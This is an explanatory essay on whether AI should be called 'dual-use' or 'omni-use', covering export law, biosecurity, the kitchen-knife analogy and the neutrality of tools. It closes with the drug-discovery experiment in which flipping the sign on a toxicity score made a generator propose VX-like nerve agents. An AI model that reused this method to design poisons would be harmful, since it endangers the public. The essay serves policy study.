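# Omni-use and dual-use: why general AI capabilities cannot be sorted into good and bad uses

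## What do "dual-use", "omni-use" and the kitchen-knife comparison mean?

A dual-use technology serves two contrasting kinds of purpose. In export law these are civilian and military, while in research ethics they are beneficial and harmful. Nuclear fission is a standard example in both fields because it is used in both power stations and weapons. Over the past few decades, lawyers, biologists and security officials have extended the term to machine tools, encryption software, virus research and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI).

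The term "dual-use" fits AI awkwardly. One model can translate a contract, plan a holiday, repair a computer program and explain a chemical reaction, so some writers think "dual" greatly understates the number of uses. They call AI "omni-use", meaning that it has very many purposes across most fields. Others see no need for a new word and compare AI to a kitchen knife, which can be used to cut bread or to wound someone. In their view, the law should focus on the person holding it. The choice of description matters in practice because a rule that suits a missile component or a bread knife may do very little about a general ability.

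### Two meanings of "dual-use"

The legal meaning of "dual-use" comes from export control, the rules a government sets on what its companies may sell abroad and to whom. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) quotes the definition in section 730.3 of the US Export Administration Regulations. Under it, a dual-use item has both civil applications and applications in terrorism, warfare or weapons of mass destruction. The European Union's Regulation 2021/821 likewise covers goods, software and technology with both civil and military purposes, including anything that could help someone build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

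Both texts classify items, such as a pump, a chip or a program. A seller may need a licence for a dual-use item even when the buyer is a respectable factory, because the same item would work just as well in a weapons plant without modification. Jonathan Tucker, a scholar of chemical and biological weapons whom Grinbaum and Adomaitis also quote, described the transfer from peaceful to hostile use as a social process in which people reinterpret the technology's purpose.

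Biologists arrived at the benefit-and-harm meaning separately. In the 1970s, the new ability to splice DNA from different organisms worried some of its inventors so much that they called for a pause, and the debate culminated in the 1975 Asilomar conference in California. After the anthrax letters of 2001, attention in the United States turned to terrorists who might learn from published research. In 2004, a US National Research Council committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink produced what is usually called the Fink Report. Grinbaum and Adomaitis credit it with the most widely accepted definition of "dual use research of concern". In paraphrase, this is research that, given present knowledge, could reasonably lead to knowledge, products or technologies that someone could directly divert, or that could threaten public health, agriculture, wildlife, the environment or national security.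 The US government's advisory board on biosecurity adopted the definition in 2007 and listed seven categories of experiment that meet it, including work that makes a pathogen spread more easily.

Two episodes gave the phrase its present importance. In 2005 a team reconstructed the influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic. According to Grinbaum and Adomaitis, the team had described its motive as "historical curiosity" and added only late in revision that the work would help protect the public against future pandemics. Some years later, two groups altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between mammals, and they also defended the work as preparation for a pandemic. Many scholars doubted this defence. The restrictions on publication that followed lasted a few months, and a freeze on federal funding lasted until 2017. The dispute was over whether the hoped-for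 benefit to public health justified creating a virus that could cause a pandemic, and the knowledge of how to make it. Nobody accused the scientists of working for an army.

The two meanings overlap, since a pathogen can also be a weapon, but something can easily fit one and not the other. High-strength carbon fibre is dual-use in the civil-and-military sense because manufacturers make both bicycles and missile casings from it. It is not dual-use in the research-ethics sense, because it is a finished material and an ethics board would have no research to review. A study of which messages persuade hesitant parents to vaccinate their children is dual-use only in the research-ethics sense. A health ministry could use it to save lives, but a campaigner with the opposite aim could use the findings to keep families away from clinics, which is a threat to public health in the Fink Report's terms.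 An army's propaganda staff might read the study with interest, but export-control lists have no entry for such studies. In general, "military" and "harmful" are poor substitutes for each other, since armies run field hospitals and most fraud is entirely civilian.

Writers on AI often shift between the two meanings. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for an early warning system on dangerous AI abilities, says that "dual-use" has conflicting definitions outside AI and that there is no standard definition of a dual-use AI capability. It therefore borrows a list of dangerous tasks from a 2023 US executive order, which applied the label "dual-use foundation model" to certain large AI systems. This usage is closer to the benefit-and-harm meaning than to the one in the export rules.

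### The kitchen knife

In the loosest usage, a dual-use technology is one that people could use for good or bad purposes. Grinbaum and Adomaitis object that this definition covers almost everything, including kitchen knives. Every household needs one, and they cite a figure that kitchen knives account for at least half of knife crime. Yet they write that it would be very strange to hold the manufacturer responsible for a stabbing. They infer that the mere possibility of misuse doesn't settle any ethical question. They suggest a stricter test, under which a technology should count as dual-use if someone can demonstrate its potential for large-scale harm, whether through malice or negligence.

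They illustrate this with germ warfare, which they say was rare, sporadic and tactical before the First World War. The specific worry about military use came later, when research on typhoid, anthrax and other agents showed that large-scale harm was possible, and this eventually led to an international convention on biological weapons. By this test, anthrax is dual-use and the kitchen knife isn't.

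Many people draw a different lesson from the kitchen knife and apply it to AI. They argue that a tool has no purposes of its own, and that an act is wrong because of the intention of the person who does it. Writing a fraudulent email and writing a birthday invitation are two separate acts, just as stabbing a neighbour and slicing a loaf are. The law already forbids fraud, burglary and murder whatever the instrument, so on this view the police should go after the people who commit them. Blunting every knife, or limiting what every AI model can do, would, they say, burden many honest users and hardly slow down criminals, who can always find another tool.

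This argument has merit, and people who worry about AI accept parts of it. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now heads Microsoft AI, is about as worried as anyone in the industry. Yet near the start of *The Coming Wave* (2023), he and the writer Michael Bhaskar say that when a technology damages society, the failure "isn't intrinsic to technology" and depends on the setting in which people use it and how they govern it. A defender of the knife comparison could agree. The disagreement is over where to apply controls. Suleyman and Bhaskar want them at every level from computer code to international treaties, and critics of the comparison more generally doubt that the harm AI can do is small enough to tolerate, as a knife's is.

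### From "dual-use" to "omni-use"

The idea behind "omni-use" predates the term's popularity. In February 2018, twenty-six researchers from universities, OpenAI and several other organisations surveyed how criminals, terrorists and governments might exploit AI. Their report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), uses "dual-use" in both of its established meanings in a single sentence, then goes further than either. It argues that some tasks that require intelligence are benign and others are not, so "artificial intelligence is dual-use in the same sense that human intelligence is."

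A school can't teach arithmetic that works for bookkeepers but not for embezzlers, and if AI is dual-use in the way human intelligence is, its developers face the same limit. Brundage and colleagues similarly concluded that AI researchers may not be able to simply avoid work that others could use to do harm, though particular lines of research might still call for special caution. They also pointed out that many tasks worth automating are themselves dual-use. People look for weaknesses in software both to fix them and to break in, and a drone that delivers parcels autonomously needs nearly the same abilities as one that delivers explosives.

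Jack Clark, the report's third listed author and then OpenAI's strategy and communications director, told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in April 2018 that the report was meant to highlight the "dual use" nature of much current technology (Clark, 2018, *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*). For example, he said, the AI technology that helps diagnose tumours from X-rays can also help train systems that surveil or target individuals. He added that because such capabilities are software that spreads widely and runs on ordinary computers, traditional control regimes did not seem to apply to them.

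Two months later, in *Import AI #99*, an issue of his weekly newsletter, Clark called AI "an inherent omni-use technology". He was discussing research on phishing, which lures people to a fraudulent web address, and explained that the same basic components can learn both to spot such addresses and to generate them. It is unclear whether Clark coined the term, but AI researchers were using it five years before it reached a general readership.

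*The Coming Wave* gave it that readership. In the book, Suleyman and Bhaskar ask whether any society can contain a group of technologies centred on AI and synthetic biology, the design and engineering of organisms. They name four features that make containment hard. The technologies develop extremely fast, have lopsided effects, are increasingly autonomous, and are "inherently general and therefore omni-use". The book uses "omni-use" where the older literature used "dual-use", and the "therefore" shows that Suleyman and Bhaskar derive the many uses from the technologies' generality.

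In the 1990s the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg had already described this kind of generality. Their "general-purpose technologies" spread through most of the economy, keep improving for a long time and prompt further inventions in the industries that adopt them. Steam power, electricity and the computer chip are the usual examples. Suleyman and Bhaskar place AI and synthetic biology in this class, and they define a "wave" as the worldwide spread of a generation of technology based on a new general-purpose one. Mitcham and Fuchs, who reviewed the book for *Issues in Science and Technology*, consider Suleyman's core analytical contribution to be his picture of AI as a fast-evolving omni-use technology, and they compare its effect on other technologies to electricity's effect on manufacturing and city life. Economists developed the concept of general-purpose technologies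 to explain growth, so they looked mainly at productive uses, while "omni-use" also covers harmful ones, such as a thief working by electric light.

Later authors have kept to this reading. *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* (2024) argues that many AI systems deserve the label because they work across a very broad range of sectors, perhaps after a little tuning. Its clearest example is the growing number of businesses that build on foundation models, large models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 that developers train once and other companies then adapt. Earlier technologies also moved from civilian to military use, as when lasers were used to blind soldiers and combustion engines to drive tanks. The paper argues that one application of those technologies gave a fair idea of what they could do, but that this isn't true of AI, because the same system may bring new abilities to almost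 any activity.

*Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) calls AI "the quintessential dual-use technology" and argues that it stands out because it combines wide diffusion with a potential for substantial destruction. The paper compares AI with railways and nuclear technology. Wide use alone is no reason for alarm, since railways spread everywhere but, on the paper's account, had no destructive potential, although armies did travel by rail. Nuclear technology had enormous destructive potential but stayed fairly secure under government control.

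### Breadth and inseparability

"Omni-use" therefore has two meanings. Suleyman and Bhaskar use it chiefly to describe how many uses a technology has. Clark's phishing example concerns a narrow task, analyzing web addresses, and he was struck that the helpful and harmful versions used the same parts. Breadth of use and overlap between helpful and harmful versions are different properties, and much confusion about AI comes from treating evidence of one as evidence of the other.

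Breadth and inseparability are properties of capabilities. A capability is something a model can do, such as predict whether a molecule is toxic or find a flaw in a program, regardless of how anyone uses the result. *Breadth* is the number and variety of uses a capability has. *Inseparability* means that nobody can remove a capability for harmful uses while keeping it for helpful ones.

A pocket multi-tool has many uses that are easy to separate. A school that worries about the blade can remove it, and the scissors, screwdriver and bottle opener will still work. A key-cutting machine is the opposite. It only copies keys, and it does so equally well for a tenant who wants a spare and for a burglar who has borrowed the original. No adjustment to the machine would make it copy keys only for honest people. The shopkeeper can ask for identification, but that checks the customer and doesn't change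 what the machine can do.

The kitchen knife falls in between. A maker can round off the tip so that the knife is much worse for stabbing but still slices bread, which separates part of the danger from the use. The edge, however, stays sharp for everyone. Defenders of the kitchen-knife comparison can accept that the same edge cuts both bread and flesh, and argue that this is why the law should focus on the user. But that approach only works if someone can tell bad users from good ones in time to make a difference.

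Grinbaum and Adomaitis point out that a large language model, the kind of AI that works with text and computer code, produces a wide range of outputs in many settings instead of serving one purpose. They think this makes its risks harder to predict than those of ordinary digital systems. This breadth doesn't determine whether a given capability's harmful uses can be separated from its legitimate ones, and the answer probably differs from one capability to the next. A developer might be able to delete some specialised piece of knowledge that few legitimate users would miss. Skill at reading code for mistakes is much harder to divide, because repairing a program and attacking it both begin with finding what is wrong with it.

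The two properties, breadth and inseparability, also defeat different kinds of control. A general model has so many uses that a legislator who tries to list every permitted or forbidden one will leave most of them out, and a company that tests the model before release can try only a sample. If breadth were the only problem, officials might still get a long way by having developers remove each harmful use as it was found. Inseparability prevents this even when the harmful uses are few and well known, because helpful users need the same capabilities. The remaining question is who should have access, and on what conditions.

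## Where does the kitchen-knife comparison fail, and is "omni-use" a better term?

The kitchen-knife comparison supports leaving the tool alone and pursuing whoever misuses it. Brian Williamson, a technology policy consultant, made this case in an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis around the time the European Union adopted its AI Act. He wrote that a sharp knife is more useful than a blunt one but also more dangerous, and that "a safe knife would be useless." He wanted lawmakers to address specific harms in specific applications and to hold people and machines to the same rule. He argued that if AI makes mass surveillance cheap, a country may need a surveillance law but doesn't need an AI law.

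Knives with rounded tips show that Williamson overstates the point, but his recommendation can survive that. It relies, though, on five premises that people who use the comparison seldom spell out:

1. Good and bad uses are easy to tell apart.
2. One user can do only limited harm.
3. The user supplies the skill and the intent.
4. The prospect of punishment deters enough people.
5. The maker can't see or influence what the buyer does.

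All five are roughly true of kitchen knives. How far they are true of AI depends on the capability and who runs the model.

### How the law treats actual knives

Even with knives, governments and other institutions do much more than punish attackers. *Regulating Multifunctionality* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) lists some of the rules. Many governments restrict carrying long knives in public, as well as particular designs such as switchblades. Airports keep almost every knife out of the passenger cabin. Surgeons need a licence, and hospitals count their instruments so that nobody leaves one inside a patient. Cookery schools train students to handle knives before certifying them, and youth camps set age limits. Criminal and civil liability also apply.

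Most of these rules don't apply to a kitchen knife because it usually stays in a kitchen. Under the airport rule, security staff take penknives even from passengers who plainly mean no harm, because they can't read the intentions of everyone in the queue and a single attacker on an aircraft could kill hundreds of people. Where both conditions hold, governments already restrict everyone instead of only bad users, and few people object.

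### Telling uses apart, and the harm one person can do

An onlooker can usually tell whether someone is using a knife to cut bread or to stab a person. But much of a language model's output is text, and the same text can serve an honest or a dishonest purpose. Lu and Lewis observe in *Governance strategies for biological AI* (2025) that many beneficial tasks in biology are hard to distinguish from malicious ones, so a developer who restricts a model risks making it less useful to honest scientists.

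Some uses are easy to recognise as harmful. In March 2022 a fake video made with AI showed President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their weapons, and it is hard to think of an innocent reason for passing that off as real. The premise that good and bad uses are easy to tell apart therefore holds for some outputs and fails for others, and which ones doesn't depend on how general the model is. A program that only predicts whether molecules are toxic is very narrow, yet researchers have shown that a drug-discovery model of this kind can be used to design poisons. A program that only looks for tumours in scans is just as narrow but is of very little use to a criminal.

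The harm one person can do with a knife is limited because the attacker must come within reach of each victim. Software removes that limit for some crimes. Grinbaum and Adomaitis give the example of spear phishing, in which a fraudster writes a deceptive message for one particular person. Language models have drastically cut the time and cost of writing such messages, so one fraudster can now address thousands of people individually. Suleyman and Bhaskar give a far more alarming example. They recall a seminar speaker who described the falling price of machines that print DNA and then said that one person today probably "has the capacity to kill a billion people." The audience refused to accept this. One speaker's estimate is weak evidence, but phishing is enough to show that the premise of limited harm can fail. The premise still holds for most of what people do with a chatbot, such as drafting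 a letter or planning a meal.

Because of this difference in scale, the kitchen knife doesn't count as dual-use under Grinbaum and Adomaitis's test of demonstrable large-scale harm. They argue that a weaker test would leave out what innovators are responsible for and whether anyone can fairly attribute the outcome to them. They offer large-scale harm only as "one possible criterion", and it needs more work before a regulator could apply it.

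Kitchen knives injure a great many people each year, so they would qualify as dual-use if "large-scale" referred to total harm. The criterion excludes them only if the term refers to the harm that one person or one accident can cause. Even then, it is unclear whether ten thousand small frauds by one person amount to a large-scale harm. The word "demonstrable" is also hard to apply to a new model, because it has no history of misuse, whereas germ warfare had one by the time governments banned it. Grinbaum and Adomaitis themselves worry about misuses that current tests don't anticipate. A regulator who waits for demonstrated harm may not act until after an attack. The alternative is to accept evidence from controlled tests, which developers and government institutes now use to look for dangerous capabilities.

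### Skill, punishment and the maker's reach

A scalpel doesn't teach surgery, so most people can't do anything very good or very bad with one. A language model can supply some of the missing knowledge. Grinbaum and Adomaitis argue that cheap, capable models lower the barriers to entry, so a wider range of people can attempt something malicious. Lu and Lewis note that in May 2025 the AI company Anthropic said it could not conclusively rule out that its latest model could give dangerous knowledge about biological weapons to people who would misuse it. Anthropic was admitting that it couldn't prove the model safe, which falls well short of evidence that a novice could build a weapon with it. How much a model adds depends on what the person already knows and what other tools they have, and testers have to measure it separately for each capability.

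The other half of the premise, that the user supplies the intent, holds up better. When a chatbot answers a question, the plan is still that of the person who asked. In a 2017 piece for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), the philosopher John Danaher thought the view of technology as neutral would lose its appeal once machines had preferences of their own and acted on them. He judged that the world was almost at that point but not quite.

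Companies now sell AI agents that take a single instruction and work out many intermediate steps on their own. The user sets the goal but may not choose or foresee a step that does damage. Coglianese and Crum compare such adaptable AI to a Swiss army knife that sharpens its own blade and reshapes it to suit the job. They say this adaptability makes AI behave more like an animal or a human being than a mechanical artifact. A prosecutor may therefore find that an agent committed a harmful act no person intended, which rarely happens with a knife.

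Coglianese and Crum acknowledge that punishment after the event has an advantage for a tool with countless uses. A court doesn't need to predict how a model will cause damage, because it can look at what happened and assign blame. This works tolerably well when the victim can recover and the culprit is easy to find. For example, a lawyer who files a brief full of invented cases can be identified by the signature on it.

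Legal liability works less well against companies. Coglianese and Crum explain that responsibility might lie with the model's designer, the supplier of its training data, a firm that adapted it or the person who used it. Courts also often ask whether a reasonable person could have foreseen the harm, which is hard to establish when models solve problems in ways nobody expected. This uncertainty gives companies less reason to be careful, because they may never lose a lawsuit.

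Deterrence is weakest against anonymous crimes and catastrophic attacks, the cases that worry people most about AI. Someone who defrauds strangers from another country under a false name may reasonably expect never to face a court. No later sentence or payment can repair the damage from an attack that kills thousands of people, and some attackers don't expect to survive it.

The premise that the maker can't see or influence use depends more on the kind of model than the comparison's other premises do. A knife maker can't see how a knife is used after selling it. Suleyman thinks inventors in general are in this position. In *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman's The Coming Wave* (2025), he writes that the people who designed the atomic bomb had no more power to prevent a nuclear war than Henry Ford had to prevent a car crash.

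That is a fair description of a published idea but a poor one of a hosted model, which runs on its provider's computers and is used over the internet. Every request passes through the provider's systems, so the provider can have the model refuse it, keep a record of it or close the customer's account. A knife maker has no such control once the knife is sold. The provider's control is limited, because it can see a request but not the purpose behind it. Coglianese and Crum also note that a few clever prompts can get around a model's safeguards. Still, the maker of a hosted model has some control over how it is used, so it can't be excused on the grounds that it could have done nothing.

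Once a developer releases an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, the premise is close to true. The developer can't watch the copies or recall them, and no provider holds records that might lead the police to a culprit. Lu and Lewis describe two powerful open-weight biological models: ESM3, which designs new proteins, and Evo 2, which can design genomes as large as those of bacteria. The developer still has some influence before release, when it chooses the training data and decides whether to publish the model.

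Developers are still not responsible for everything. Grinbaum and Adomaitis compare the responsibility of AI researchers to that of parents, which is real but limited. They want to divide responsibility among everyone who contributes to an outcome, from the people who choose the training data to the final user, whereas the knife comparison places all of it on the user.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

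Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a conclusion fairly close to Williamson's but reject one of his premises. In their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they treat AI as a powerful general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet. They expect its effects to spread over decades, because businesses and institutions change slowly even when inventions arrive fast.

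On misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model usually lacks the information to distinguish good uses from bad ones. A persuasive email to a company's staff may be marketing or phishing, depending on facts the model doesn't have, such as who is sending it and where the link leads. Training the model to refuse such requests would either block honest marketers or fail to stop fraudsters, who can make each request look innocent. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want the main defences to be in email filters, web browsers and the security of the organisations that criminals attack. They call this approach resilience and prefer it to nonproliferation, the attempt to keep powerful models in a few trusted hands.

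Critics of the knife comparison usually treat the inseparability of good and harmful uses as a reason to control access to models. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude nearly the opposite, that if nobody can remove the harmful use from the model, society should put its effort elsewhere. The disagreement depends largely on whether downstream defenders can keep up with attacks. They have a good chance against phishing, since a filter can inspect the link, a firm can reset a stolen password, and a failure usually costs money that a bank or insurer can replace. Defenders would have much less room for error with an engineered disease.

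The claim that the model lacks context is also weaker for hosted models than for open-weight ones. A provider can review everything an account has requested over several weeks. Fifty near-identical emails in the names of fifty different banks don't resemble a marketing campaign, even if each would look legitimate on its own. The essay makes a strong case against relying on the model's refusals alone, but a weaker one against using a provider's controls as one defence among several. The point about phishing doesn't depend on the essay's forecast of slow adoption, though defenders would have less time to prepare if AI spread quickly.

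### Are tools neutral?

People who use the knife comparison often add that tools have no values of their own. The philosopher Joseph Pitt gives a full defence of this claim in *Guns Don't Kill, People Kill* (2014). Boaz Miller, who disagrees with Pitt, summarises his argument in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2021). Pitt argues that if an artifact contains values in any interesting sense, someone must be able to identify them by examining it. Nobody can, so artifacts contain no values, or contain them only in a trivial sense. Pitt defines a value as a person's endorsement of some state of affairs, which then motivates that person to act, and on this definition it is hard to see how a bridge could have one.

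Pitt chose this example to reply to Langdon Winner, a political theorist who had argued in 1980 that some artifacts have politics. Winner's most famous case was a set of unusually low overpasses above the parkways on Long Island, New York. He claimed that the planner Robert Moses had deliberately made them too low for buses, which kept Black New Yorkers who relied on public transport away from the beaches. Later scholars have disputed the history, and Miller takes no side on it. Pitt asks where on the blueprint the racism is. He sees many numbers there, including the height of the overpass and the depth of the roadbed, but he finds no principled reason to call one a value and the other a measurement. He also asks about the values supposedly in the finished bridge: "do they have colors? How much do they weigh?"

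Miller replies that values needn't motivate anyone. He can value the beauty of mathematics without any urge to do it. He prefers to define a value as any basis for ranking some states of affairs above others, which leaves open whether an object can embody one. He also points out that designers' values are often effective because people overlook them. Bars that divide a city bench into separate seats stop homeless people from lying down, but most passers-by notice only a bench. This example shows only that many people miss the value, and Miller goes on to argue that designers and historians can find it.

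Under his method, an artifact embodies a value if its function is itself value-laden, if certain physical features are necessary to perform that function well, and if those features have no other reasonable justification. This gives Pitt the principled distinction he asked for. The depth of a roadbed has an ordinary engineering reason, while the height of the overpasses, if Winner's history is right, had no reason except to exclude people.

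The knife is an unusually favourable example for Pitt's side. Miller quotes two other philosophers, Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes, who reject neutrality but accept that a knife's function is clearly separate from the ends it serves. Their counterexample is the sea dike, whose function is to protect people from flooding. That function is hard to describe without mentioning safety.

Guns are more contested. Peter-Paul Verbeek, another philosopher of technology, argues that a gun turns the person holding it into a potential gunman. Miller is sympathetic but cautious, because people's experiences of carrying guns vary widely. He carried an M-16 for about three years in a non-combat military role, and it felt to him like a heavy broomstick. Geoffrey Canada, who grew up in the South Bronx, recalled that carrying a gun as a teenager made him feel like a superhero, and that he knew he would eventually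 fire it.

Miller's conditions lead to different conclusions about different parts of an AI system. Skill at finding flaws in software has an obvious legitimate purpose, so by his method it doesn't embody an attacker's values. A mechanism that makes a chatbot refuse to discuss weapons exists only because its developer wanted to prevent certain outcomes, so it does embody the developer's values. A commercial chatbot usually contains both, so "AI is neutral" may be true of an underlying ability but false of the product people use.

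Even if a technology is neutral, that doesn't settle whether it should be controlled. Dynamite is about as neutral as a knife, since it opens tunnels and kills people, but governments license it because of the damage it can do. Suleyman and Bhaskar call the idea that technology is "value neutral" "so reductive and simplistic that it's almost meaningless", although they also hold that technology's failures aren't intrinsic to it. Both claims can be true if a technology can have no fixed tendency to do harm and still change who holds power. The historian Melvin Kranzberg made much the same point when he said that technology "is neither good nor bad; nor is it neutral", a line that Schneier and Sanders (2025) apply to AI in *Scientists Need a Positive Vision for AI*.

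### What "omni-use" corrects and what it leaves out

Suleyman and Bhaskar propose "omni-use" as a more appropriate word than "dual-use" for AI and synthetic biology. It corrects the mistaken suggestion that uses fall into two separate groups. Coglianese and Crum cite a study that sorted people's uses of large language models into at least a hundred categories, while some Swiss army knives have just over thirty tools. The count depends on how finely one divides the categories, but the contrast is still useful because an official could write a sensible rule for each of thirty tools, whereas even the companies that build foundation models are often surprised by what customers do with them.

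Many of these uses also can't be classed as good or bad. Coglianese and Crum imagine a restaurant that uses a foundation model to take orders, which seems harmless, and then lets the same model answer customers' questions about allergies. A wrong answer could kill someone. No one here is a soldier or a criminal, so a policy based only on separating good users from bad ones would miss this risk.

One objection is that every technology is omni-use to some degree. People open letters with dinner knives, and electricity has had countless uses for over a century. Suleyman and Bhaskar agree that all technology is omni-use to some extent, but write that AI and synthetic biology magnify this feature. They regard autonomy, by contrast, as new.

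A difference of degree can be large enough to matter, as the hundred categories suggest, but this is true only for some AI. Coglianese and Crum note that "AI has many uses" might mean that engineers build many different tools, each for its own purpose, or that one tool serves many purposes. They cite a count of more than 1,300 non-military uses of AI in the US federal government as of 2023. That count covers many different systems, so it is little guide to how much any one of them can do. For a tool that only classifies tumours, a regulator can often specify in detail how it should be designed and who may use it. Regulators would lose this workable method of control if they treated the tool as omni-use just because it is AI.

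"Omni-use" also describes only how broad a model's uses are, not whether the harmful ones can be separated from the helpful ones. Someone can know that a model has a thousand uses without knowing whether its developer could remove the ten worst. The drug-discovery model that researchers used to design poisons was built for a single task, so "omni-use" describes it badly, yet its helpful and harmful uses relied on the same predictions. Someone who worried only about omni-use systems might never have examined it.

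Despite its faults, the label "dual-use" has practical consequences. In export law it can mean that a seller needs a licence, and in biology it can mean that a committee reviews an experiment. "Omni-use" has no such consequences, and they would be hard to attach to it, because a rule that applied to everything with many uses would apply to computers and electricity. A defender of the term could reply that it is only a description and that lawmakers should look elsewhere for a threshold. That is reasonable, but good thresholds are scarce. Grinbaum and Adomaitis report that US biosecurity guidelines called for scientists to consider scenarios that were "highly unlikely but still credible", across fourteen categories of damage. Biologists found such language very hard to apply, and the guidelines made little lasting difference to their work.

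Some reviewers think the idea makes control look hopeless. Mitcham and Fuchs, in *AI's Wave* (2024), estimate that three-quarters of *The Coming Wave* argues that containment is impossible, and a late chapter then insists that it must be possible. They find many of the book's remedies naive. When Suleyman calls for an Apollo programme on AI safety, they reply that landing on the moon was a well-defined engineering task, while making AI safe is much more like ending poverty. Captain Brad Worley, who reviewed the book for the US Air Force's Air University Press, judged most of its ten proposed steps "grandiose and largely unattainable" because of cost and bureaucracy.

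Much of this pessimism comes from how Suleyman and Bhaskar define containment in the book, as an overarching ability to control, limit and if necessary close down a technology at any stage. No government has had that power over electricity. But they also say that in most cases containment means more modest steps, such as stopping one use or denying access to harmful people, and the provider of a hosted model can do both.

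The history of earlier general-purpose technologies also supports a less gloomy view, because steam's many uses didn't prevent regulation. Williamson points out that regulators never tried to control steam as such and instead made rules for railway safety, which remained useful when diesel and electric trains arrived. He presents their patience as a virtue, but the US Congress didn't pass its first law on steamboat boilers until 1838, after explosions had killed many passengers.

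Changing the word would probably not change policy much. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a review of 55 analogies for AI, notes that calling AI a tool draws policymakers' attention to reliability and engineering, while calling it a weapon raises questions about proliferation. It also describes a 2011 experiment in which people who read that crime was a "beast" tended to recommend more law enforcement, while people who read that it was a "virus" gave more weight to public health remedies. But most people in both groups still chose law enforcement, though the majority was smaller in the "virus" group.

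Lu and Lewis raise a different complaint about "dual-use", which also applies to "omni-use". They argue that the term encourages governments to focus on reducing the worst risks while losing as few benefits as possible, and to overlook that the benefits often won't arrive without help. Companies have too little commercial incentive to look for new antibiotics or to treat extremely rare diseases, so Lu and Lewis want public money for AI research in both areas. They also support larger projects, such as sequencing the wildlife of US public lands to provide training data for biological models.

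Most of the uses that "omni-use" covers are good, but the term doesn't necessarily draw attention to them. Suleyman and Bhaskar use it in a book that, by Mitcham and Fuchs's summary, argues that people already pay too much attention to the benefits of AI and too little to the dangers. Lu and Lewis see the reverse problem in biosecurity policy. They could both be right, since investors may be too enthusiastic while biosecurity officials are too cautious. Neither "omni-use" nor "dual-use" helps a government decide how much to spend on antibiotics.

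## What did the drug-discovery experiment on toxic molecules show?

The drug-discovery model that researchers used to design poisons belonged to Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company in Raleigh, North Carolina, that looks for new medicines mostly by computer. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss federal institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited the company to its 2021 conference on how new science might affect the treaties against chemical and biological weapons. The organisers wanted a talk on how someone could misuse drug-discovery AI.

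Sean Ekins, the company's chief executive, and his colleague Fabio Urbina had never considered the question, even though the company had worked on Ebola and on toxins that attack the nervous system. They decided to test it on their own software. With Filippa Lentzos, a security scholar at King's College London, and Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory, they described the result in a commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022. Ekins's slides for later talks, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, recount the experiment and describe the commentary's difficult route to publication.

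### Reversing one preference

A molecule generator proposes a chemical structure, other models predict how that structure would behave in the body, and a score based on those predictions steers the next proposals. The company's generator normally rewarded a predicted effect on the disease and penalised predicted toxicity. For the experiment, the team rewarded predicted toxicity instead, so the generator searched for molecules that were both biologically active and poisonous. They also steered the search towards compounds like VX, a nerve agent and one of the most toxic chemical weapons developed in the twentieth century.

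In under six hours on the company's own server, the generator produced 40,000 molecules that scored within the team's chosen threshold. They included VX and many other known chemical warfare agents, which the team recognised by comparing the structures with public databases. None of these agents had been in the training data. Many of the remaining molecules were new, and the model predicted that they would be more toxic than any publicly known agent.

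*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computer methods for designing cancer drugs, describes the alteration as "little more than a change in sign". The skill that had gone into finding safe medicines carried over to the new goal, so the team didn't have to start from scratch.

### Why drug developers need to predict toxicity

Many substances that act strongly on the body can also damage it, so drug developers spend much of their time ruling candidates out. A new medicine has traditionally taken 10 to 15 years to get from discovery to approval, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a working group of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The report explains that prediction shortens the early stages because a company can screen thousands of candidates on a computer, drop the ones that look dangerous and make only the most promising.

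The predictions can be accurate. The working group cites a model that averaged 87% balanced accuracy across nine kinds of toxicity test, covering 190,000 chemicals. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of toxic chemicals and the share of harmless chemicals that a model classifies correctly.) The animal tests were only 81% reproducible on average, so the model did slightly better on these tests than repeating the animal experiments would have.

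If a developer deleted this ability to keep it from poisoners, the generator would still propose molecules with strong effects on the body, but it could no longer predict which of them would also harm the patient. Chemists would find out later, from animals or from volunteers in clinical trials, and would probably miss some dangers altogether. Medicines would become less safe, slower to develop or more expensive to develop, and probably all three. The loss would also affect regulators, who can use toxicity predictions to decide which industrial chemicals to test first, and manufacturers, who may soon use them to draft safety sheets with handling instructions for workers.

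The ability to predict toxicity can't be split into a safe part and a dangerous part, even though medicines and nerve agents are easy to tell apart. Suppose a model ranks a thousand molecules from the safest to the most poisonous. A drug developer starts at one end of the list and a poisoner at the other, but both need the ranking to be right, so any improvement to it helps them equally. Good and bad uses can therefore be inseparable even in a very narrow tool.

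It may still be possible to separate some good uses from bad ones. A drug company needs to know whether a molecule is too toxic to use, but it seldom needs to know which of two lethal molecules is worse. A firm that sells toxicity predictions online could therefore label every molecule above a certain level of toxicity "unacceptable" and give no further detail. A poisoner could still use the label to tell poisons from medicines, but not to pick the deadliest poison. The missing detail would also hinder people who study highly toxic molecules for good reasons, such as inspectors who have to choose protective equipment against a nerve agent that nobody has described well in public.

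### Predicted poisons and real ones

Nobody made or tested any of the 40,000 molecules. The team had a list of structures with a predicted toxicity for each. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* reasonably concludes that the experiment showed how easily a drug-design tool can be redirected and how productive the search then is, and that this danger doesn't depend on whether any particular molecule on the list is actually poisonous.

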